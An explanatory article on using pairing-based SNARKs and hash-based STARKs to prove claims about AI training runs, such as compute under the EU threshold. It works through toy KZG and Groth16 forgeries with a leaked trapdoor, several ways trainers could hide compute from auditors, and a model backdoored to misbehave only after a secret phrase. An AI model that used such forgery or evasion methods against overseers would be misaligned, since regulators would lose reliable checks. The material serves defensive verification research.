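# Pairing-Based SNARKs and Hash-Based STARKs for Proofs about AI Training

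## Succinct proofs and the two ways to build them

A succinct proof is a short string that one party can use to convince another that it ran a computation as claimed, without the other having to rerun it. Theorists worked out the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and engineers have since made it practical, mostly for blockchains. An AI developer could also publish a succinct proof with a claim about a training run, such as the total computing power it used. Outsiders could check the proof, which would reveal neither the model nor the data.

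Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, point out weaknesses in ordinary audits. An auditor who wants to be sure how a model was trained has to retrain it, which is very expensive. The company being audited may be paying the auditor, and it may not want to show the auditor its model. A proof that anybody can check would ease these problems, provided that trainers can afford to make it and nobody can forge it.

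Two families of succinct proofs matter most here. One relies on elliptic curves and produces proofs of a few hundred bytes, but someone with a large quantum computer could forge them. The other relies on hash functions and produces proofs hundreds of times larger.

### A training run as a computation

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the network turns a batch of examples into predictions, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the network's layers and computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. In the update, the program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step uses the new weights. Once the starting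 weights, the order of the data, the random numbers and the exact arithmetic are fixed, the run is a long calculation with only one correct result.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), counting each addition or multiplication of two numbers as one. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, so the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The backward pass takes about 4. A run with P weights and T tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × P × T FLOP, or 6 × 10²² FLOP for 10 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens. This calculation is easy, but establishing that P and T are what the trainer claims is hard.

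### What a proof has to guarantee

The prover, here the trainer, makes the proof, and the verifier, here the auditor, checks it. The statement is the public claim, for example that a training program, run for 100,000 steps on a data set with a published fingerprint, produced weights with another published fingerprint. The witness is the secret information that makes the statement true: the data, the weights and every intermediate value. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write this as an equation C(x, w) = 0, where C encodes the computation, x is the public part and w is the witness. The trainer claims to know a w that solves this equation.

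Such a system should have five properties:

- Completeness: an honest trainer with a true statement can always get it accepted. If the run really used 6 × 10²² FLOP, the proof of that figure passes.
- Soundness: a false statement has no more than a negligible chance of acceptance. A trainer that used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot pass off the run as one of 10²³.
- Knowledge soundness: a trainer that gets a proof accepted must actually hold a witness. It must have the data set behind the published fingerprint.
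- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The auditor learns that the run stayed under a limit, and learns nothing else about the weights or data.
- Succinctness: the proof is much shorter than the witness, and usually much faster to check than the computation is to run. An auditor with a laptop could check a run that filled a data centre.

A claim about fingerprints means almost nothing without knowledge soundness. A fingerprint is far shorter than a data set, so practically any fingerprint has some data set that matches it. Proving that one exists therefore doesn't show what the trainer did. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, makes the same point about passwords. Cryptographers formalise "knowing" with an extractor, an algorithm that could recover the witness from any prover that succeeds.

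The formal definition of zero knowledge uses a simulator, an algorithm that never sees the witness but can produce something the verifier cannot tell apart from a real proof. If such a simulator exists, the real proof cannot leak the witness.

Succinctness has no agreed threshold. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, require proof size and checking time to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. Thaler accepts any proof whose length grows more slowly than the witness. This looser definition seems more useful in practice, since a proof with a better growth rate is not always smaller at realistic sizes.

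A succinct proof is also not necessarily zero-knowledge, although people often use "ZK" as a label for both properties. The a16z crypto article *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)* warns that a developer may choose a software library because its name contains "ZK" and then leak the witness. For a trainer, that could reveal information about the weights.

### Why these are arguments

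Strictly speaking, most of these objects are arguments, not proofs. A proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. With an argument, convincing "proofs" of false statements exist, but finding one would take an impractically large amount of computation.

Designers accept this weaker guarantee in exchange for succinctness and stronger privacy. Thaler reviews strong evidence that strictly sound proofs cannot be succinct for general computations. According to *A Review of zk-SNARKs* (2022), a system cannot combine perfect soundness with perfect zero knowledge, but arguments with perfect zero knowledge exist for very general statements.

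Cryptographers measure the strength of an argument in bits. Cheating a system with 128 bits of security takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and the usual recommendation for these proofs is at least 100 or 128 bits. Soundness therefore depends partly on what computers can do. If a new kind of computer makes the underlying problem easy, false statements become provable without any change to the old proofs.

### From computation to polynomials

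Nearly all modern systems follow the same pipeline. Software first translates the computation into constraints, which are algebraic equations between values. In a common format, the rank-1 constraint system (R1CS), every constraint has the form a × b = c, where a, b and c may be sums of other values. The values belong to a finite field, usually the whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the decimal numbers used in ordinary training must be converted to field elements. The number of constraints largely determines how much computation proving takes.

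Next, the prover packs all the constraints into a few polynomials. Take two multiplications from a forward pass, 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. Choose polynomials that take the right values at X = 1 and X = 2:

- A(X) = 2X, with values 2 and 4
- B(X) = 2X + 1, with values 3 and 5
- C(X) = 14X − 8, with values 6 and 20

Both multiplications are correct exactly when A(X)·B(X) − C(X) is zero at 1 and at 2, in other words when (X − 1)(X − 2) divides it. Here it does:

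A(X)·B(X) − C(X) = 4X² − 12X + 8 = 4·(X − 1)(X − 2).

With N constraints instead of two, the same construction gives a single identity, A·B − C = H·Z, where Z is the product (X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − N) and H is the quotient of A·B − C divided by Z. Similar checks ensure that A, B and C describe one consistent run, so that the output of one layer is the input of the next.

Suppose the trainer cheats and claims 4 × 5 = 21. C becomes 15X − 9, and the left side becomes 4X² − 13X + 9, which is −1 at X = 2, so no H can make the identity true. The auditor could find this by checking every constraint, but comparing the two sides at a random point r takes much less work and will almost certainly expose the lie. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so whatever constant the trainer offers as H, the two sides here agree at no more than two points of the field.

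One random check is enough even for very large computations, because a single arithmetic error makes the polynomials differ at almost every point. For example, a trillion constraints (about 2⁴⁰) give polynomials of degree below 2⁴¹. In a field with about 2²⁵⁶ elements, a false identity passes one random check with a probability of about 2⁻²¹⁵.

### Commitments, hashes and Merkle trees

The trainer can cheat on the random check if it knows r in advance. With r = 10 in the example, the false left side equals 279 and (r − 1)(r − 2) equals 72, so the trainer can pass by offering H = 279/72, which exists in most finite fields. The trainer therefore has to fix its polynomials before r is chosen. It does this with a polynomial commitment, a short value that binds the trainer to one polynomial and lets it later prove the polynomial's value at any point the auditor names.

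One way to commit to data is to hash it. A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output, typically 256 bits, called a hash (the "fingerprints" above are hashes). Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, which would be a collision.

Hashing a whole file commits to it, but checking one entry then requires the whole file. A Merkle tree lets the verifier check an entry without the rest of the file. The prover hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, the Merkle root. To open an item, the prover sends it along with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For a billion weights (about 2³⁰), that path has 30 levels, so an opening needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. To open the same position to two different values, the prover would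 have to find a hash collision.

### Removing the conversation

So far the auditor has to be present to choose r, which is inconvenient if thousands of people, or a court ten years later, may want to check the proof. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this requirement by replacing the auditor's random choices with hashes.

The transform makes r the hash of everything the trainer has sent up to that point, including the commitments. Changing H therefore changes r, so the trainer cannot fit one to the other. Thaler explains this design through two alternatives that fail. If the trainer draws r itself, nothing forces it to draw honestly. If r is the hash of the round number, it is random enough, but the trainer can compute it beforehand and choose H to fit. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) also attributes soundness to making the commitment before computing the hash that sets the challenge.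 The usual security analysis treats the hash as an ideal random function, called a random oracle.

The hash must also cover the statement being proved. Several widely used systems left it out, and researchers found critical vulnerabilities as a result. A trainer using such a system might see the challenge first and then adjust part of its claim to match. Even in a correct version, the trainer can privately try many opening messages until one yields a favorable r, so non-interactive proofs need wider security margins than interactive ones.

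### Where the two families part

The two approaches share most of this pipeline. Thaler finds that the polynomial commitment alone determines whether a proof could resist attack by a quantum computer and whether the system needs a secret setup, both of which matter a great deal here.

Pairing-based SNARKs commit with elliptic-curve groups. In such a group, computing gˢ from a public element g and a number s is easy, but recovering s from gˢ, the discrete logarithm problem, is infeasible for ordinary computers. A pairing is an extra operation that lets the verifier check a multiplication between numbers hidden in this way. A commitment to a polynomial is one group element, however large the polynomial. These systems require a setup that publishes parameters derived from a secret number, the trapdoor, and anyone who learns the trapdoor can forge proofs. Groth16, the system with the smallest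 proofs, combines the polynomial and cryptographic steps into one, but it relies on the same kind of groups and its setup also has a trapdoor.

Hash-based STARKs commit to a polynomial with a Merkle tree. The prover evaluates the polynomial at many more points than are needed to define it and builds the tree over the resulting table. This redundancy makes the table an error-correcting code. If the table is eight times as long as the polynomial's degree, the tables of two different polynomials differ in at least seven eighths of their entries, so a few random openings will expose a prover who switches polynomials. The verifier also needs a further test to give evidence that the table comes from a polynomial. There is no secret to leak, but each opening must include its path of hashes, which makes the proof larger. Ethereum IPTF, which publishes privacy guidance for institutions that use the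 Ethereum blockchain, gives typical sizes of about 200 bytes for Groth16 and 50 to 200 kilobytes for STARKs.

Some systems fall between the two. Liang and colleagues describe commitments that use discrete logarithms without pairings. These commitments avoid the trapdoor, but a quantum computer would still break them.

The terms "pairing-based" and "hash-based" distinguish the two families more reliably than "SNARK" and "STARK" do. SNARK stands for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, and an argument from either family can be one. STARK stands for scalable transparent argument of knowledge. "Scalable" means that proving time grows only slightly faster than the size of the computation and that checking is very fast, and "transparent" means that there is no secret setup. A non-interactive STARK is therefore also a SNARK, and a16z crypto notes that all STARKs in use are non-interactive,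 as far as its author knows. But many people use "SNARK" only for systems with a secret setup, and "STARK" for the products of the company StarkWare and their close relatives. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Lavin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists SNARKs in its table of proof types as having a trusted setup and no quantum resistance, though it presents these as tendencies.

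Quantum computers threaten the elliptic curves behind pairing-based SNARKs much more than the hash functions behind STARKs. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, solves discrete logarithms efficiently. The best known ordinary methods take around 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit elliptic curve, while the work in Shor's algorithm grows only as a modest power of the number of bits, so larger curves would not help for long. Grover's algorithm, from 1996, gives a smaller speedup, reducing a search that takes N tries to about √N. Longer hash outputs can offset this. In principle, a quantum computer could find a collision in a 256-bit hash in about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, but according to Thaler, a 384-bit output restores the original margin.

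## What a proof about training can state

Proof systems can handle any statement written as a calculation, so the usefulness of a proof about training depends largely on how its statement is worded. Four kinds of claim matter for audits. A provenance claim ties a model to the algorithm and data that produced it. A compute claim sets an upper limit on the number of operations used. A workload claim describes the type of training, for example that it included no reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates the model's outputs, and the updates favour those with high scores. A property claim gives a measured result for the finished model, such as its loss on a set of test texts.

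| Claim | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The training algorithm, and commitments to the data and the final weights | The data, the weights and all intermediate values |
| Compute | The limit, the rule for counting operations, and a commitment to the final weights | The same, and possibly the model's exact size and number of training tokens |
| Workload | The permitted type of training, and a commitment to the final weights | The same, and possibly settings such as the size of each update |
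| Property | The model's architecture, the test, the result, and a commitment to the weights | The weights and the values computed during the test |

### Where a model came from

Garg and colleagues introduced the zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), such a proof establishes that running a declared learning algorithm on a committed data set produced a committed model. The trainer publishes an algorithm A and two commitments, then proves that it knows data D and weights W that match the commitments and satisfy W = A(D, s), where s is the seed for the random choices made during training. The definition assumes that the trainer may cheat in any way, and that the auditor follows the procedure but may try to extract secrets from what it receives.

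In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Policharla (2024), who co-authored the 2023 work, uses health insurance to illustrate the need for such proofs. US law allows insurers to use only five factors to set premiums, including age, location and tobacco use. Deleting the forbidden factors from the data is not enough, because age and location, combined with facts such as household income, can reveal a person's race or gender. Policharla concludes that an audit has to cover the entire training process.

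An insurer could instead prove three things without revealing its data or model: that the data set has certain statistical properties, that the model was trained on that data set, and that the same model answered every customer's query. Without the last proof, the insurer could certify one model and use another. The team demonstrated its methods on logistic regression, a much simpler technique than a neural network.

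### Testing a committed model

Proving a full training run is expensive because every step adds a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to the computation. zkLLMPoT avoids this cost by proving a property claim. Its proof covers only a forward pass of the finished model, so the length of the training run makes no difference. The protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measurement, such as the loss, and a range of acceptable results.
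2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor picks the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and commits to the intermediate values and the result. It then proves, layer by layer from the output back to the input, that the committed weights give this result.
5. The auditor accepts if every check passes and the result is in the range.

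The trainer has to commit before it sees the test sequences, because otherwise it could train the model on them. Outsiders who check the proof later cannot tell from it whether the auditor leaked the sequences in advance, so they have to trust that the auditor did not.

The auditor can compare the loss on two groups of texts, which can reveal unfairness, or look for an unusually low loss on one document, which suggests that the model has memorised it. The auditor can also test the model on requests that it should refuse. Useful differences in loss can be large enough to detect. For example, in published results that Liang and colleagues cite, extra training on biomedical text lowered the loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. The auditor would still need calibration data to choose an acceptable range for a new task.

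For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a test sequence of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. For a model with 13 billion weights, it took 131 seconds. Checking a proof took less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models were 17 to 20 megabytes. Committing to the weights took longer than proving, at a little over two minutes per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model. The trainer can reuse that commitment in later audits.

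The team estimated these proving times by timing the main operations separately, using artificial numbers in arrays of the same dimensions as the real models, and adding up the results. For the comparison across model sizes, it also interpolated some of the times. The team did not time a complete proof, which could take longer, but the figures suggest that testing a model of this size is practical.

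A property claim also gives little evidence about behaviour outside the test. A model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase would almost certainly pass a test on randomly drawn prompts. If a model instead misbehaves on 1% of prompts, an auditor who draws 300 at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers the misbehaviour. Proving those 300 results one at a time, at 131 seconds each, would take a single A100 about 11 hours.

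zkLLMPoT's commitments rely on discrete logarithms, so a trainer with a large quantum computer could open the same commitment to different weights and choose its model after seeing the test.

A proof of a model's test results doesn't show how much compute the trainer used. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP, one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and a stolen copy of either could all yield valid proofs. An excellent result might suggest a large training run, but a better algorithm can reach the same result with less compute. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a proof as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

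### Why regulators want compute claims

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as it stood on 27 July 2026). By the 6 × P × T estimate, a model with 100 billion weights exceeds this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

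EU lawmakers adopted amendments to the Act in May 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, but left the threshold unchanged. The Commission can still revise it without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A proof that a run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP would remain useful if the threshold rose, but might not help if it fell.

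The developer supplies the compute figure. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land. A developer below the threshold has nothing to report under this rule, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that crossed the threshold and didn't report it.

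The Commission can classify an unreported model itself if it learns of one. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it lists powers that it gained on 2 August 2026, including demanding information, requesting access to a model for testing, and fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. These powers make lying risky. But access to a finished model mainly helps the Commission measure the model's properties, which zkLLMPoT also does. It doesn't reveal how many operations went into training. A compute proof would therefore add more than a property proof for a regulator with these powers.

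Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that enforcement of compute thresholds relies on self-reporting because there is no technical method for verifying training. They argue that any future international agreement on advanced AI would face the same problem with higher stakes, since an agreement is only a declaration if nobody can verify it. One government also cannot simply fine another for a false report. According to their paper, recent governance analyses describe zero-knowledge proofs as promising but currently impractical for the largest training runs.

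### What a compute or workload claim has to include

A compute claim generally contains a provenance claim. Calculating 6 × P × T takes a single multiplication, but the proof also has to show that a run with these values of P and T produced the committed weights. Proving this takes a lot of computation, which a trainer could reduce by proving only randomly chosen steps. The trainer can keep P and T secret and prove only that the total is below the limit. It may then have to pad the computation, because the size of the proof or the time needed to make it can otherwise reveal the size of the run.

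A trainer can hide compute in the starting weights. Suppose it spends 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a secret run, declares the result to be its starting weights, and trains for another 10²⁴ FLOP. A proof of the second run is sound, but it accounts for only about a twentieth of the model's real compute. The statement can prevent this by requiring the trainer to generate the starting weights from a public random seed. If the trainer starts from an existing model, it must also prove the earlier run and add the two totals.

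Training data can also hide compute. A trainer can run a large undeclared model, collect its answers and use them to train a smaller one. The proof then covers only the smaller model's training. Publishing a commitment to the data doesn't help, because it fixes the data without showing who or what wrote them.

As algorithms improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model, which weakens compute thresholds. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to revise its threshold. A regulator might therefore also want a workload claim, which states what the operations were for. An international agreement could, for instance, allow companies to run existing models but ban large-scale reinforcement learning.

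To prove that a run included no reinforcement learning, the trainer has to show which loss it used at every step. Liang and colleagues note that common methods for training a model on preferences or rewards change the loss but not the architecture. Publishing the architecture would therefore not be enough. Committing to the data before the run gives some further evidence, because in ordinary reinforcement learning the model generates its training examples during the run, and a data set fixed beforehand cannot contain them.

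Even so, a trainer could comply with the claim's wording while defeating its purpose. It could have another model generate millions of answers on other machines, score them, keep the best and add them to the data set before committing to it. The declared run would then be ordinary training on text, and the claim would be true. But the new model would learn much of what it might have learned from reinforcement learning.

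### Runs that nobody declares

All of these claims concern a computation that the trainer has chosen to describe. Soundness rules out false claims about that computation, but not the existence of other runs. A company could publish a valid proof for a small model while training a much larger one in another building. Better cryptography would not reveal the second run, because the auditor would need to know about the other building.

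A limit on everything a company trains therefore also requires chip accounting. An inspector counts the chips, works out the most they could have computed in a given period, and subtracts the work that the company has proved or otherwise explained. That work has to include serving customers as well as training. If much capacity is left over, the company has to explain it.

Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 90 days they could perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Real workloads never reach the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data. The company proves work equal to 30% of the maximum and says that waiting accounts for the rest. If the chips reached 40%, the proof omits about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a secret run above the EU threshold.

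Counting chips is therefore too crude on its own, and the inspector also needs a physical record of what the machines did that the trainer cannot alter. Power meters could show how heavily the chips were used. Devices on the network cables could record hashes of the traffic between chips, and the trainer would then have to prove that its declared workloads account for that traffic. This would link the proof to particular machines at particular times, which a proof about numbers alone cannot do. The inspector would first have to find the machines, using sales records, customs data or intelligence about hidden data centres.

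## How pairing-based proofs work and how a recovered trapdoor forges them

Pairing-based SNARKs are small because the trainer and the auditor can calculate with the trapdoor, a secret number used in the setup. They never see this number, which stays hidden in points on a curve. The auditor can then make one check at that number instead of checking the whole computation.

### Hiding numbers in curve points

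An elliptic curve consists of the points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 3, where x and y are whole numbers modulo a large prime. A fixed addition rule combines any two points into a third point on the curve. For a public point G, [s] denotes the sum of s copies of G (written gˢ earlier). On common curves, these sums repeat after a prime number of steps, roughly 2²⁵⁵, so s behaves like an element of a finite field.

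Repeated doubling makes [s] quick to compute. Doubling [1] three times gives [2], [4] and [8], and [13] = [8] + [4] + [1]. A 256-bit s needs only about 500 additions, counting doublings. Recovering s from [s] is the discrete logarithm problem, and there is no known similar shortcut for it on ordinary computers.

People who don't know the hidden numbers can still do some arithmetic with them. Adding [a] and [b] gives [a + b], and adding three copies of [a] gives [3a]. But nobody knows a feasible way to get [ab] from [a] and [b]. A pairing partly fills this gap. It is a function e that maps two points to an element of a different group, and that element depends only on the product of the two hidden numbers. So e([a], [b]) equals e([c], [d]) exactly when ab = cd. The output is not a curve point and cannot go back into the pairing, so a verifier can check one multiplication of hidden numbers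 but not a chain of them.

Few curves have a pairing that is fast enough to use. The two most commonly used are BN254 and BLS12-381. Each has two groups of points, one for each input of the pairing, but the examples below use a single group for both inputs to keep things simple.

### The KZG commitment

In 2010, Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*, showed how to commit to a polynomial of any size with a single point. Their scheme, KZG, has four steps:

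1. Setup: a trusted party picks a secret number τ, publishes the structured reference string [1], [τ], [τ²], …, [τᵈ], and deletes τ. The number d is the highest degree that the scheme supports.
2. Commitment: the trainer multiplies these points by the coefficients of its polynomial p and adds the results. This gives [p(τ)], the value of p at τ, although the trainer doesn't know τ.
3. Opening: to show that p(z) = y, the trainer computes the quotient q(X) = (p(X) − y)/(X − z) and sends [q(τ)]. The division leaves no remainder exactly when the claim is true.
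4. Check: the auditor uses the pairing to test whether q(τ)·(τ − z) = p(τ) − y. In full, the test is e([q(τ)], [τ] − [z]) = e([p(τ)] − [y], [1]).

Here is an example modulo 101, with τ = 7 and p(X) = X² + 3X + 5:

- The reference string is [1], [7], [49].
- The commitment is [49] + 3·[7] + 5·[1] = [75].
- The trainer claims that p(2) = 15.
- The quotient is q(X) = (X² + 3X − 10)/(X − 2) = X + 5.
- The opening proof is [7] + 5·[1] = [12].
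- The check is 12·(7 − 2) = 75 − 15, and both sides equal 60.

The trainer handles only points and never uses the number 7. Here τ has so few possible values that anyone could find it by trying them all, but in real schemes it has about 2²⁵⁵.

Suppose the trainer wants to claim that p(2) = 50. Dividing p(X) − 50 by X − 2 gives X + 5 with a remainder of −35, so the trainer would need the point [τ + 5 − 35/(τ − 2)]. The trainer can use the reference string to add up powers of τ, but not to divide by τ − 2. Kate and colleagues' scheme relies on the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that nobody can compute [1/(τ + c)] for any c, even with the whole string.

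According to the textbook chapter *Polynomial Commitment Schemes*, a commitment on BLS12-381 takes 48 bytes and an opening takes another 48, however large the polynomial is. But the trainer needs a long reference string with one point for every coefficient, which comes to about 50 gigabytes for a billion coefficients.

### Opening a commitment to a false value

Now suppose the trainer knows τ = 7. To claim that p(2) = 50, it computes (75 − 50)/(7 − 2) = 5 and sends [5]. The auditor checks that 5·5 = 75 − 50 and accepts.

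This proof is identical to one an honest trainer could have sent. The polynomial 5X + 40 also equals 75 at X = 7, and it equals 50 at X = 2, so an honest trainer with that polynomial would have sent the same commitment and the same proof. A total of 10,201 polynomials of degree 2 or less share the commitment [75] modulo 101. The commitment binds the trainer only because the trainer can't find a second polynomial that matches it.

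Finding a second one is as hard as finding τ. If someone presents both X² + 3X + 5 and 5X + 40 for the same commitment, anyone can subtract them:

(X² + 3X + 5) − (5X + 40) = X² − 2X − 35 = (X − 7)(X + 5).

The difference must be zero at τ, so τ is either 7 or −5, and comparing [7] and [−5] with the published point [τ] shows which. *Polynomial Commitment Schemes* uses this argument to prove that commitments are binding as long as τ stays secret.

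Suppose p records the work done in a training run, and p(2) is the total in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The true value is 15, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. A trainer who knows τ can claim a value of 5 instead. The trainer computes (75 − 5)/5 = 14 and sends [14]. The check passes because 14·5 = 75 − 5, so the auditor accepts a total of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold.

A forger doesn't need to know the polynomial. A rival that has only the point [75] can subtract [50] and divide the result by 5, which means multiplying by 81 because 5·81 = 1 modulo 101. This gives [5], the false opening from before. The rival could then forge a proof, using the trainer's own commitment, that the run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

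A full proof system built on KZG fails in the same way. In PLONK, which is widely used, the trainer commits to its polynomials, and the auditor then tests an identity such as A·B − C = H·Z at a random point r. Committing before r is known constrains the trainer only if the commitments are binding. A trainer that knows τ can commit to anything, wait for r, and open H at r to whatever value balances the equation. The Fiat–Shamir transform doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that the commitments come before r.

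### Groth16

Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, tests the identity directly at the secret point τ, without a separate polynomial commitment. Let a, b, c, h and z be the values at τ of the polynomials A, B, C, H and Z that encode the constraints. If every constraint holds, then ab = c + hz. For the earlier example (2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20), the identity at τ = 7 is 14 × 15 = 90 + 4 × 30.

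The setup uses four more secrets, α, β, γ and δ, and publishes various points made from them. A proof consists of three points, [A], [B] and [C]. Leaving aside some random masks that provide zero knowledge, A is α + a and B is β + b. Multiplying them out gives

(α + a)(β + b) = αβ + (βa + αb + c) + hz.

The auditor can calculate the part of the bracket that depends on the public statement. The trainer packs the rest, along with hz, into C. The whole verification is then one equation:

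A·B = α·β + V·γ + C·δ

V is a number that summarises the statement, and the auditor computes [V] from the statement and the public parameters. The auditor then checks the pairing equation e([A], [B]) = e([α], [β]) · e([V], [γ]) · e([C], [δ]). The secrets α and β force the trainer to use the same witness throughout. The secrets γ and δ prevent the trainer from moving values between the public and private parts.

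Somebody who knows the secrets can satisfy this equation for any statement at all. Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, in *Snarky Ceremonies*, write out the procedure for a version in which γ is 1. Pick A and B at random, then solve for C:

C = (A·B − α·β − V·γ)/δ

This forgery uses no data, weights or training run. For example, let α = 3, β = 4, γ = 2 and δ = 5, with V = 10 for the statement being proved. With A = 7 and B = 11, the formula gives C = (77 − 12 − 20)/5 = 9. The same A and B also work for a contradictory statement with V = 20, using C = 5.

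This procedure is Groth16's zero-knowledge simulator. Anyone who obtains the secrets can run it, and no test can distinguish its output from an honest proof. Kohlweiss and colleagues cite an earlier result that no such system can be both zero-knowledge and sound against someone who controls the setup.

A trainer can also forge a proof knowing only τ. Suppose it makes the false claim that 4 × 5 = 21, which changes c from 90 to 96. No polynomial H satisfies the false identity everywhere, but the equation only has to hold at τ. The trainer therefore follows the honest procedure, except that it solves 14·15 = 96 + 30h modulo 101 and gets h = 24. It then multiplies the point [z/δ], which is in the public parameters, by 24 and puts the result into C.

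Without the secrets, forging a proof is about as hard as finding them. Kohlweiss and colleagues consider attackers who make new points only by combining points they have received. If such an attacker gets a proof accepted without having a witness, its calculations give an equation that can be solved for a hidden number in the setup. This supports the soundness of Groth16, but only as long as discrete logarithms remain hard to compute.

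### Proof sizes and security levels

A Groth16 proof consists of three points. On the BN254 curve, two of them take 32 bytes each and the third takes 64, for a total of 128 bytes. On BLS12-381, the total is 192 bytes. Two designs from 2024, Pari and Polymath, have slightly smaller proofs but are less established. A PLONK proof takes about 400 bytes, according to Ethereum IPTF. These sizes don't depend on the length of the computation, so a proof about a frontier training run could in principle be just as small, though generating it would take an enormous amount of computation.

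These curves are somewhat weaker against ordinary computers than their size suggests, because a pairing lets attackers move a discrete logarithm problem from the curve into a finite field, where better methods exist. Cryptographers designed BN254 for 128 bits of security, but since those methods improved in 2016, they usually put it at about 100. In an audit for the cryptocurrency Zcash, NCC Group (2019) found that BLS12-381 also falls short of 128 bits, and common estimates are around 120. An attack of 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still far beyond any ordinary computer, but BN254 leaves little margin for a proof that has to last for decades.

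### Setup ceremonies

Whoever generates τ could keep a copy, and nobody can prove that they have deleted a number. Projects therefore hold setup ceremonies, in which many people generate τ together and none of them sees it. *SoK: Trusted setups for powers-of-tau strings*, by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, explains the basic protocol, in which participants take turns, each multiplying their own secret into the string.

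Suppose the first participant picks 2 and publishes [1], [2], [4]. The second picks 54, multiplies [2] by 54, and multiplies [4] by 54². Since 2·54 = 7 modulo 101, the new string is [1], [7], [49]. The final τ is the product of the two secrets, so if either participant deletes their secret, the other can't recover τ. The same holds for any number of participants, so one honest person is enough. Each participant also has to prove that they know their secret, that the string still has the right structure, and that the secret isn't zero, because a zero would wipe out all earlier contributions.

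Wang and colleagues list more than 40 ceremonies. Zcash held one of the first in 2016, with six participants. A later one for KZG drew 141,416 contributions. An auditor can also take part, and if it deletes its own secret, it doesn't have to trust anyone else. Outsiders who check the proof would still have to trust that at least one participant was honest.

Groth16 makes this more laborious because its setup has two phases. Many projects can share the first phase, but the second is specific to one computation, and Kohlweiss and colleagues require at least one honest participant in each. A trainer that changes its training program would need a new second phase. PLONK avoids this because one reference string works for every computation up to a maximum size. For a trainer that revises its code every few weeks, avoiding repeated setups is probably worth making each proof 200 to 300 bytes longer.

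Wang and colleagues also found that many projects had not kept the intermediate records of their ceremonies, and some had lost even the final results. An auditor or court examining a proof years later might be unable to check where its parameters came from.

### Setups that failed without a quantum computer

A setup can also fail through simple mistakes. *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, by the security firm zkSecurity, describes two live applications that used Groth16 and whose developers had skipped the last step of the setup. The setup software starts with placeholder values, which at least one participant must replace with random ones. Because nobody did, two parameters that should have been independent were identical, and anyone with an ordinary computer could forge proofs.

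An attacker took about $5,000 from one of the applications. Well-meaning hackers emptied the other, which held roughly $1.5 million, before a thief could. zkSecurity knows of no earlier exploits against live zero-knowledge circuits. A later scan of several blockchains found no other vulnerable application with much money at stake.

The participants in Zcash's 2016 ceremony followed the protocol, but the research paper behind it contained an error, so the published parameters included values that should have been left out. Anyone with a single valid proof could have used these values to prove false statements and create unlimited coins without detection.

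Honest proofs verified correctly in all three systems, so ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. An auditor who relies on a pairing-based proof about training should therefore inspect the published parameters as well as the code that encodes the training run. zkSecurity says its own audits often left out the parameters, and it now insists on reviewing them.

### One discrete logarithm for every forgery

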